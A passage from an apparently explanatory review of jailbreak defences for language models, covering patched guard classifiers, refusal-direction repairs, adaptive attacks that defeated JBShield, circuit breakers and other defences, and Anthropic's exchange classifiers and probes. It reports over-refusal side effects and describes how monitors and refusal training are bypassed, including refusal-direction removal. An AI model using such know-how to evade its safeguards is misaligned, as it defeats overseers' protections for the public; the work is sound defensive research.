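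Fine-tuning only slightly increased the guard's refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat. This may slightly understate the increase for ordinary requests in general, because the fine-tuning data included other WildChat requests and the guard's earlier training probably didn't. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned what WildChat requests look like.

When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the original examples, the ASR across both kinds of test was 12%. With the full set of generated variants, it was about 1.3%. A more capable generator also helped, though less consistently. Many of the variants were flawed. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions, but it was about building a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency.

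The altered strategies are weaker evidence than new attack families would be. The altered cipher attack, for example, used a different code, and the altered many-shot attack used more examples. The defender had already trained on the underlying strategies, so these attacks are a harder version of the easiest grade of "unseen". To test protection against a new family, the researchers would have had to train on five strategies and attack with the sixth. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of test on a different defence, which was weak against PAIR after training on three other families.

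### Patches on real systems

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same method on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack an earlier classifier. Engineers split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a new classifier on those variants. The ASR on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, but both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later prompts probably reused earlier strategies.

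Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but release could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more harmless biology text could probably reduce them.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe patching in practice in more detail. They followed a filter at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs some of them, through six rounds of updates. In each round, staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. Checking and selecting from these takes another three hours, and training takes six hours on eight processors.

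A round therefore takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over about two months in 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the generating models were weak. Diagnosis may not avoid this problem, since some of the attacks that still worked on ReFAT also made the model switch out of English.

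The Sangfor study also shows how much patches helped against threats they didn't target. Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques, and three were kinds of harmful content the filter had never covered. The table gives the filter's F1 score out of 100 for each threat, in the order Sangfor patched them. The last column shows how much of the eventual improvement came from patches for earlier threats.

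| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own patch | After its own patch | Improvement from earlier patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | none possible |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 4% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 24% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 16% |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 22% |
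| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 27% |

Each patch largely solved the problem it was made for, and later patches did not undo that gain. But earlier patches gave only limited protection against later threats. Five rounds of patching raised the score for mathematical disguise by about 11 points, and the patch made for that technique then added 28. Patches protected much better against other versions of the same technique. The final filter scored between 92 and 97 on three test sets that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published attacks and did not use for training.

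Patching also reduced false alarms in some cases. The original filter blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests, and the patched one blocked 1.7%. Sangfor's system writes harmless examples in the same style as the attack and keeps those that the current filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, so the filter learns that role-play is not harmful in itself. The patch for Fable 5 increased false alarms on coding requests, so patching commonly, but not always, increases over-refusal.

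### Attacks that nobody notices

These results all depend on the developer finding out about the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect harmful replies afterwards, even if checking them before sending would be too slow or expensive. Anthropic's report describes several ways to learn of jailbreaks, including slower, more powerful classifiers that review past conversations, and payments of $1,500 to $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks in the domains Anthropic guards most closely.

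Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly a filter goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023, arranged by date. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained the filter every week, using its own verdicts as labels instead of new human labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

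This patching was effective and took little effort, but it worked because the jailbreaks in the collection changed gradually. Piet and colleagues also tested the filter on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of attack missing from the collection. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful replies. When the filter labels a new attack harmless, training it on that label can't correct the mistake.

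They therefore built a separate monitor that looks for a jailbreak's effects. When a reply appears harmful, a language model separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt. The monitor then combines the rest with ten other harmful questions, and flags the prompt if the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks.

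The monitor also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, so Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically. The monitor is designed to find universal jailbreaks, so it may miss one that works for only a single question.

Another approach is to look for unfamiliar prompts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, found that a widely used filter blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in an encoded form. Their own filter measures how far each prompt is from those it knows:

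*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* is the vector for the new prompt, *μ* is the average vector for known safe or known unsafe prompts, and Σ measures how much the known prompts vary. If a prompt is far from both averages, the filter treats it as new and updates itself. In the paper's tests, the filter typically needed two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

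However, a harmful prompt can look familiar. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the six Sangfor threats, it never flagged either kind of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary, so it never updated itself against them. For the other four threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the examples.

Sangfor uses a similar measure based on meaning and sends clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations to its staff, but it still learns of most new kinds of harmful content from customers. A person also has to confirm each threat before training starts. Ming and colleagues keep this step to make it harder for an attacker to feed the system misleading examples.

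### Staff, access and repeated work

Two hours of staff time per threat is far less than a repair like ASGuard takes. Computing time matters less, since both small filters and small diagnosis-guided models can train within a day.

A filter is also easier to update than the model it protects, and it doesn't need access to that model's weights. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. Diagnosis has this disadvantage only if the repair involves retraining the main model, and adding a probe doesn't require that.

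The work may also need repeating for each new model, because a repair inside one model may not suit another, as Deng and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen. A single filter, however, can screen prompts for several models.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested whether developers can avoid some of this repetition by borrowing defences from similar models. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and turned the replies into vectors. The distance between models *i* and *j* is

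*D*ᵢⱼ = ‖*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ‖ / √*m*

where *m* is the number of prompts and *μ*ᵢ contains model *i*'s average reply vector for each one. Two models are close if they give similar replies.

The defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. Helm and colleagues chose the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 models, then tried it on other models. The defences worked less well as the distance between models grew. On 30 models, using the closest model's defence cut the ASR by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for using that of a random model from the same provider. With a stricter judge, the reductions were much closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

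Defences developed on three well-chosen models achieved 93% or 99% of the reduction in attack success rate available from all 23, depending on the judge. This suggests that a company with dozens of models may not need to develop a separate defence for each. The main transfer experiment and its controls cost about $1,000.

However, these defences mostly made the models refuse more of everything. Among the 23 models, compliance with harmless requests fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks not used to choose the examples, ASR fell by about as much as harmless compliance did. Helm and colleagues did not test filters or repairs to a model's internals, so it is unclear whether a more selective defence would transfer as easily.

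### One harmful answer or many

How much a delay matters depends on what an attacker can do in the meantime. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs prolonged access to a jailbroken model. It may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious damage.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same reasoning to response times. Taking a month to respond is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, but may be fast enough if a novice would need months of help.

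Anthropic's 2025 report relies on the slower scenario. It assumes that someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but thought that fundamental weaknesses could take weeks to months. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards offer less protection if a little help is enough.

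Computer security includes both kinds of case. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a higher score to techniques that work on many tasks. It would also raise the rating for a single sufficiently dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow or unreliable. The rating can also rise if no fix is likely soon.

If a patch isn't ready in time, the developer can restrict access, as the 2025 safety case suggests. This can also cut off ordinary users. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said the government had by then given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak.

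### Days of exposure: a worked example

A simple calculation can show how speed and breadth trade off. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that 12 new attack families appear in a year. A patch takes 2 days and also stops 20% of later families, while a diagnosis takes 30 days and stops 60% of them. The total exposure in days is

*E* = *t* × [1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

where *n* is the number of families, *t* is the number of days needed to stop each one that gets through, and *s* is the share of later families stopped in advance. The 1 stands for the first family, which always gets through.

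| Strategy | Days to stop each family | Families that get through | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches alone | 2 | 9.8 | about 20 |
| Diagnosis alone | 30 | 5.4 | 162 |
| Patch first, diagnosis after | 2 | 5.4 | about 11 |

With the combined strategy, engineers patch each successful attack within two days, and the diagnosis reduces the number of later attacks that succeed. The calculation leaves out families that arrive before the diagnosis is done and assumes that repairs after the first don't broaden the protection. If each repair stopped a further 20% or 60% of the attacks that would otherwise get through, exposure would fall to about 12 days for patches alone and 6 for the combined strategy, but the ranking would stay the same.

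Diagnosis alone would still do worse than patches alone even if it were broad enough to stop every later family, because the first family would remain open for 30 days, longer than the total exposure with patches. To do better, diagnosis would have to take less than about 3.6 days. That seems optimistic for an unfamiliar jailbreak, although a developer who can reuse earlier findings about the refusal direction might manage it.

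Slow detection also makes diagnosis more valuable. If each new family went unnoticed for ten days, exposure would be 118 days with patches alone, 216 with diagnosis alone and 65 with both. Adding a diagnosis to the patches would save 53 days instead of 9. Diagnosis alone would leave less exposure than patches alone if detection took more than about 32 days. That threshold would be nearer two months if the calculation included families that arrive before the diagnosis is done.

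The combined strategy beats patches alone only if a diagnosis stops more later attack families than a patch does. The 60% figure for diagnosis has less support than the 20% figure for patches. At Sangfor, earlier patches provided 4% to 27% of the eventual improvement on later threats, which is a different measure but gives some idea of how much patches help against new attacks. The evidence for diagnosis is less consistent. For example, DeepRefusal worked far better against CodeAttack on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B. No study seems to have tracked a diagnosis-guided defence through a year of new attacks.

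The ranking also depends on measuring risk in days. If an attacker needs weeks of help, a jailbreak that lasts two days may be almost useless, and patches alone could be enough. If an attacker needs only one answer and acts at once, the number of jailbreak families that get through matters more than how long each keeps working. Diagnosis alone would then be safer than patches alone, despite its 162 days of exposure, because it lets through 5.4 families a year rather than 9.8.

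## Tests by attackers who know the defence

The exposure calculation assumed that new attack families arrive at a steady rate. Real attackers choose their attacks, and a capable one will study the defence and look for a way past it. Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) reported so far come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist such an attacker. Researchers who have attacked defences this way have defeated most of the ones they tried, whether or not those defences were based on a diagnosis.

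### Why ordinary tests overstate protection

The figure a developer needs is the success rate of the best possible attack:

worst-case ASR = max over *a* in *A* of ASR(*a*)

where *A* contains every attack that an adversary could mount. Researchers can test only a few of these, so the highest rate they find is a lower bound. An average over the tested attacks is lower still. In the five-model comparison by Coalson and Hong, fail-closed alignment had an average ASR of 1.6%, latent adversarial training (LAT) 2.1% and DeepRefusal 3.3%. If an attacker had picked the most successful of the six attacks for each model, the averages would have been 6.6%, 9.3% and 12.2%, about four times as high.

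Attacks missing from the test can matter much more. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined how developers test their defences and found two common shortcuts. Some developers reuse a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models, and others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Many developers also train their defences on examples from the same sort of collection, so a near-zero ASR may show only that the defence has learned to block prompts from that collection.

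Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) showed in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that an ordinary test score can be misleading. They trained a probe on the middle layer of Vicuna-7B, and it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts from attacks that took it into account. A guard classifier did better, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. But a different kind of attack succeeded against the same guard 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

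### What a fair test requires

Nasr and colleagues follow a rule from computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. In one experiment, their attack on MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the design and 95% with full knowledge.

The attacker also needs enough computing power and enough attempts. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it within a day. A test that allows few attempts can also hide a weakness. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply in steps. The detector's developers let an attacker see its score and try again. The share of harmful requests that got through rose with the number of rounds and reached 11.1% after nine, when the test stopped.

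Human testers are the third requirement. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence can therefore survive an automated search and still have a weakness that people can find. The result doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program, because it compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program.

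The attack also has to target the finished model. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which covers attacks on models with public weights, warns that durability tests mislead unless researchers derive the attack again against the defended version. In the R2D2 experiment by Lan and colleagues, new attack strings succeeded more than twice as often as old ones.

Even a strong attacker doesn't guarantee a sound test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit depended on the text in one of its internal slots during scoring. Depending on that text, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, even though the attack, prompts and judge stayed the same.

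### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues applied these principles to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and checked the successes by hand. Ten of the tests concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The other two concerned jailbreaks.

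| Defence | Approach | Threat | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training on harmful output | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Protective prompts | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
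| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |

The benchmarks differ between rows, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. PIGuard, for example, may have faced an easier or harder test than the other filters. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though determined ones can get past them.

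The circuit breaker result matters most for this comparison. Zou and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test in which the attacker alters the input embeddings. Zou and colleagues had found success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on the two circuit breaker models in this test, but Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both.

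That result is limited evidence about hosted chatbots, because their users can type words but can't alter embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models. It also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as answered if any of about 20 replies was harmful. With one reply per request, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%, still several times the original figures.

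An automatic judge can misclassify replies from circuit breaker models, so it helps that Schwinn and Geisler also checked some by hand. They found one error among 20 replies the judge had counted as successful attacks and three among 20 it had counted as failures, so the judge probably did not inflate the result.

The 2025 test removed the main objection, because Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with text prompts. Circuit breakers may still stop many existing jailbreaks.

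### Lessons from computer vision

Researchers who study image classifiers went through this cycle earlier and found that training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection once attackers adapted. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only kind of adversarial training that has produced meaningful robustness searches for new attacks against the current model throughout training. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of alteration that the search allowed.

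By that standard, the main training methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the developer updates during training | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Attack strings | Yes, for that kind of string |
| CAT, LAT, MixAT | Damaging changes to embeddings or activations | Yes, for changes within the allowed size |
| Fail-closed alignment | One optimised refusal direction per round | Partly |
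| ReFAT | The refusal direction, by averaging | Partly |
| DeepRefusal | Nothing, as the direction is fixed beforehand | No |
| Circuit breakers | Nothing, as training uses no attacks | No |
| Filters retrained on reported jailbreaks | Nothing during a training run | No |

The methods that most fully meet the standard use ordinary adversarial training, without diagnosing how jailbreaks work. Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT to replace the search for damaging changes with a method that takes less computation. But they compared the refusal direction only with random directions, so a real search might find more damaging changes.

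Updating the target during training doesn't always help, either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compares a version of DeepRefusal that recomputed the refusal direction during training with one that kept it fixed. Removing the refusal direction from the finished model succeeded on 75.8% of requests for the recomputed version and 0.2% for the fixed one. The paper reports that the recomputed direction was unstable, so the training may often have removed something unrelated to refusal. Resisting one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In 2024, R2D2 resisted machine-optimised strings but let through most of PAIR's reworded requests.

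### JBShield

JBShield is a good test of whether a diagnosis holds up against an attacker who knows the defence, because its design is based on an account of what jailbreaks look like inside the model. According to that account, a jailbreak prompt activates both a "toxic" concept, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" concept, which separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones.

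For each concept, the developer finds the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most and computes a direction there from about 30 examples of each kind. When a new prompt arrives, JBShield measures how far its last-token activation has moved from a reference average and in what direction. The score for a concept is

*s* = cos(*h* − *m*, *v*)

where *h* is the activation, *m* is the average for harmless prompts (for the toxic concept) or plain harmful ones (for the jailbreak concept), and *v* is the concept's direction. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. A second component can then strengthen the toxic concept and weaken the jailbreak concept, to steer the model back towards a refusal.

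JBShield's designers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against attacks modified to mislead JBShield. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that the designers neither described the modified attack in detail nor released its code. Derya and Sunar confirmed that a standard attack didn't evade the defence, then designed their own with full knowledge of the model and of JBShield. Their attack's ASR averaged 46.2% over five settings.

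That average leaves out requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. If those count as failures, about 43% of the 500 attempts succeeded. The second component helped, but the ASR was still between 23.5% and 30.7%. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples still left the ASR against the detector between 43.6% and 64.1%. The weakness therefore seems to lie in the design. JBShield checks one layer per concept and requires both signals, so losing either one disables it.

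### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar then examined how their successful prompts had affected the model. JBShield had missed the prompts at the layers it monitored, but comparing several layers revealed an unusual pattern. They built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that checks for this inconsistency between layers.

RTV computes a refusal direction at each of three layers, 18, 25 and 32. For the last five tokens of a prompt, it then calculates

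*F*(*l*, *p*) = cos(*r*ₗ, *h*ₗ(*p*))

where *r*ₗ is the refusal direction at layer *l* and *h*ₗ(*p*) is the activation of token *p*. The result is a list of 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint. RTV measures the fingerprint's distance from the average for harmless prompts and from the average for plain harmful ones, using the same kind of distance as AdaptiveGuard. It flags the prompt if even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

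A plain harmful request passes this check, because the model should refuse it anyway. RTV flags prompts that resemble neither group, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. JBShield, by contrast, needs examples of each attack family and assumes the developer knows which family an attack belongs to.

With a threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. A service that receives 100,000 legitimate prompts a day would get about 5,000 false alarms at the first setting and 1,000 at the second.

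RTV did worse than JBShield on three of the nine standard attacks, each tested with 50 prompts. It caught 58% of PAIR's fluent, reworded prompts (JBShield caught 77%), 72% of AutoDAN's (97%) and 88% of GCG's (98%). It matched or beat JBShield on the other six. A developer who replaced JBShield with RTV would therefore be better protected against the new attack but less protected against PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG.

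Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its layers, averages and threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With so few requests, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Most attempts reached the 600-step limit, but the successful ones took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a moderately higher limit would not have helped much.

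Derya and Sunar's explanation for the low figure is less convincing. They argue that an attacker faces a conflict, because weakening refusal moves the activations away from those of a harmless prompt. But a weaker refusal signal should make a harmful prompt look more like a harmless one, as it did in the early studies of the refusal direction. The published scores also have the wrong sign. The direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, so harmful prompts must have the higher average score along it, yet they report positive scores for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts. They may have reversed the direction, which wouldn't affect detection but would undermine their argument about a conflict. RTV's resistance more plausibly comes from the difficulty of matching all 15 numbers at once.

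### Did the diagnosis help the attacker or the defender?

Any fixed rule gives an informed attacker something to aim at, whether it came from a study of activations or from a collection of old jailbreaks. JBShield depended on two published concepts, and attackers who knew about them succeeded nearly half the time. RPO and the filters were not based on such a diagnosis, and most of them did at least as badly in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

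Retraining JBShield's detector on more examples of the same kind didn't help, but studying what the attack had done at other layers led to a better defence. This is the strongest example so far of diagnosis helping after an incident, though it rests on one small model and a test that RTV's own designers ran. JBShield's 0% also came from its designers' own adaptive test, so RTV's 7% is somewhat doubtful until outsiders have tried to beat the defence. Nobody has reported human testing of RTV, or an adaptive attack that starts from fluent prompts like PAIR's. Derya and Sunar also leave open whether attackers who can alter embeddings would defeat RTV, as other attackers have defeated detectors that apply a similar distance measure to raw activations.

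A direct comparison would test a defence built by tracing how jailbreaks work and an ordinary defence against the same attackers. In the closest experiment, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a guard classifier trained on labelled text did far better than two probes that read the model's activations. The probes were simple, and their developers hadn't traced what jailbreaks change in the model, so the experiment isn't a fair test of that approach, but it does show that reading the model's internals gives no advantage by itself.

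### ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment

No published test seems to have used text prompts that attackers designed specifically to defeat ReFAT, DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, but none of these three. The three defences' low ASRs are therefore roughly as strong evidence of robustness as circuit breakers' low ASRs were before 2025.

Fail-closed alignment has had the most demanding text tests of the three. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR anew against every defended model, which is a better test than reusing old prompts, but they didn't redesign the attacks around the defence. Some of their additional tests were uninformative because the attacks rarely worked even on the original models. Encoded requests and requests without vowels succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against the original models and 0.1% against the defended ones.

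In a different kind of adaptive test, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoy Direction Optimization*, 2026) gave attackers the weights of several defended versions of Llama-3-8B and let them adapt their attempts to remove refusal. The worst-case ASR was 60% for ReFAT, 58% for RepBend and 75% for circuit breakers. ReFAT has no official code, so the researchers presumably trained their own version.

Their own defence shows the gap between fixed and adaptive tests most clearly. It adds a decoy signal so that attackers looking for the refusal direction find the wrong one. With the decoy, the standard removal technique succeeded on 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 85% without it, but adaptive attackers reached 65%. These figures show what can happen to a model with public weights, and they don't predict how often text prompts would succeed against a hosted model.

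### Does publishing a diagnosis help attackers?

Tracing the mechanism has clearly helped attackers when a model's weights are public. The finding that one direction largely controls refusal led to simple tools for removing refusals, and Muhamed and colleagues note that thousands of models modified this way are available online. The same finding made the defences ReFAT and DeepRefusal possible, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

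The risk for hosted models seems smaller. The DeepRefusal paper acknowledges that its findings could inform future jailbreaks, but argues that the practical risk hardly increases, because the attack it describes requires control of the model's activations. Coalson and Hong accept that explaining a failure can make it easier to exploit, so they describe the general weakness without releasing new jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues published their attack results because they thought it more dangerous to let developers rely on defences that don't work.

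Keeping a defence's general design secret probably gives little protection, since attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. Exact thresholds and calibration data may be more worth keeping secret. Derya and Sunar had both, along with the model's weights, when they attacked JBShield, and nobody has tested how well their attack would work without them.

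## Deployed systems: what developers use and what testing shows

Most of the defences compared so far protect small open models in experiments. The companies behind leading models train them to refuse, screen conversations with guard classifiers and probes, restrict access to the riskiest abilities, and review past conversations for misuse. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how its classifiers failed and what it changed. It found its main fix by working out why the system as a whole let attacks through, not by tracing what jailbreaks did inside the model.

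### The classifiers of 2025

Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. They permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemicals. A language model turned the rules into training examples for two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it.

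According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

This approach is closer to patch-and-retrain than to diagnosis, but the training starts from rules about harmful content instead of a list of reported attacks. In that respect it resembles circuit breakers, which are also meant to cover kinds of harm rather than kinds of prompt.

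### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Further testing showed that the system was vulnerable to two kinds of attack, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Both exploited the fact that the output classifier checked the reply without the prompt, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together.

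The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in context. Cunningham and colleagues gave their existing kind of input classifier access to the reply as well as the prompt, without special training for the new task.

The engineers diagnosed a flaw in the system's design. They attributed the failures to the classifier lacking the prompt, which gave them reason to expect that supplying it would help. They didn't trace what the jailbreaks changed inside Claude, so their fix isn't a diagnosis-guided defence. It isn't ordinary patching either, because it didn't consist of adding the successful attacks to the training data.

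Examining the system's design can also reveal faults that no study of activations would. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the software around the model sometimes worked as jailbreaks. For instance, if a bug keeps part of a conversation from reaching the classifier, neither retraining the classifier nor repairing the model's refusal direction will help.

The attacks often made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less. This loss of performance now offers little protection. In tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found an average loss of 33.1% for the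 small Haiku 4.5, but effectively none for more capable models under the most advanced jailbreaks.

### How much safer did the redesign make the system?

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, to find a single jailbreak strategy that would get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

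The tests covered four systems: the 2025 design, the exchange classifier, a two-stage version that uses less compute, and a final version that adds a probe. The intervals below are calculated from the test counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
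| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but it rests on only two vulnerabilities. If discoveries arrive independently at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution:

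P(*k*) = *λ*ᵏ*e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!

where *k* is the number found and *λ* is the number expected. Finding two is reasonably likely for any *λ* between about 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing those limits by 226 (thousand queries) gives the interval in the table, and its upper end is the same as for the older design.

The exchange classifier might be no safer than the other system. If the two were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time.

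The three later systems all judge the reply together with the prompt, so their results can be pooled, which gives somewhat better evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the campaigns were comparable, a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. But Anthropic changed the rules before testing the two-stage version. It gave testers sample questions and marking schemes, replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and stopped counting queries against a credit limit. Better guidance should make testers more successful, whereas no longer counting queries may encourage them to send more weak attempts, which lowers the rate per query.

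Some of the improvement may come from a more capable judge rather than from including the prompt. The older system used a small model to judge replies. The exchange classifier used a model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which made the system about 50% more expensive. Testing the new judge on the replies without the prompts would have separated the two effects.

Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find against the exchange classifier, which suggests an improvement, though again from very few cases. Four of the 13 strategies against the older design worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

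### A cheap first check

The two-stage version needs less than a fifth of the computation the exchange classifier did. A small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block. The small classifier can flag many harmless conversations because the larger one checks them before any are refused. Newer models and more efficient software also contributed to the saving.

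No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A system that withstands a reward programme may therefore still be vulnerable to experts who work in other ways.

### How the production probe works

For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. Claude already computes activations for every token it reads or writes, so the probe only has to combine these numbers. For token *t*, it calculates

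*z*ₜ = *v* · *h*ₜ + *b*

where *h*ₜ is one long vector made of the token's activations at every layer, and *v* and *b* are learned. A high *z*ₜ means the conversation looks harmful at that point. During training, the probe averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't cause a false alarm. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens does the same job and requires less memory.

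The training labels create a difficulty. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe must decide while the reply is still being written. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating those as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's share of the loss by

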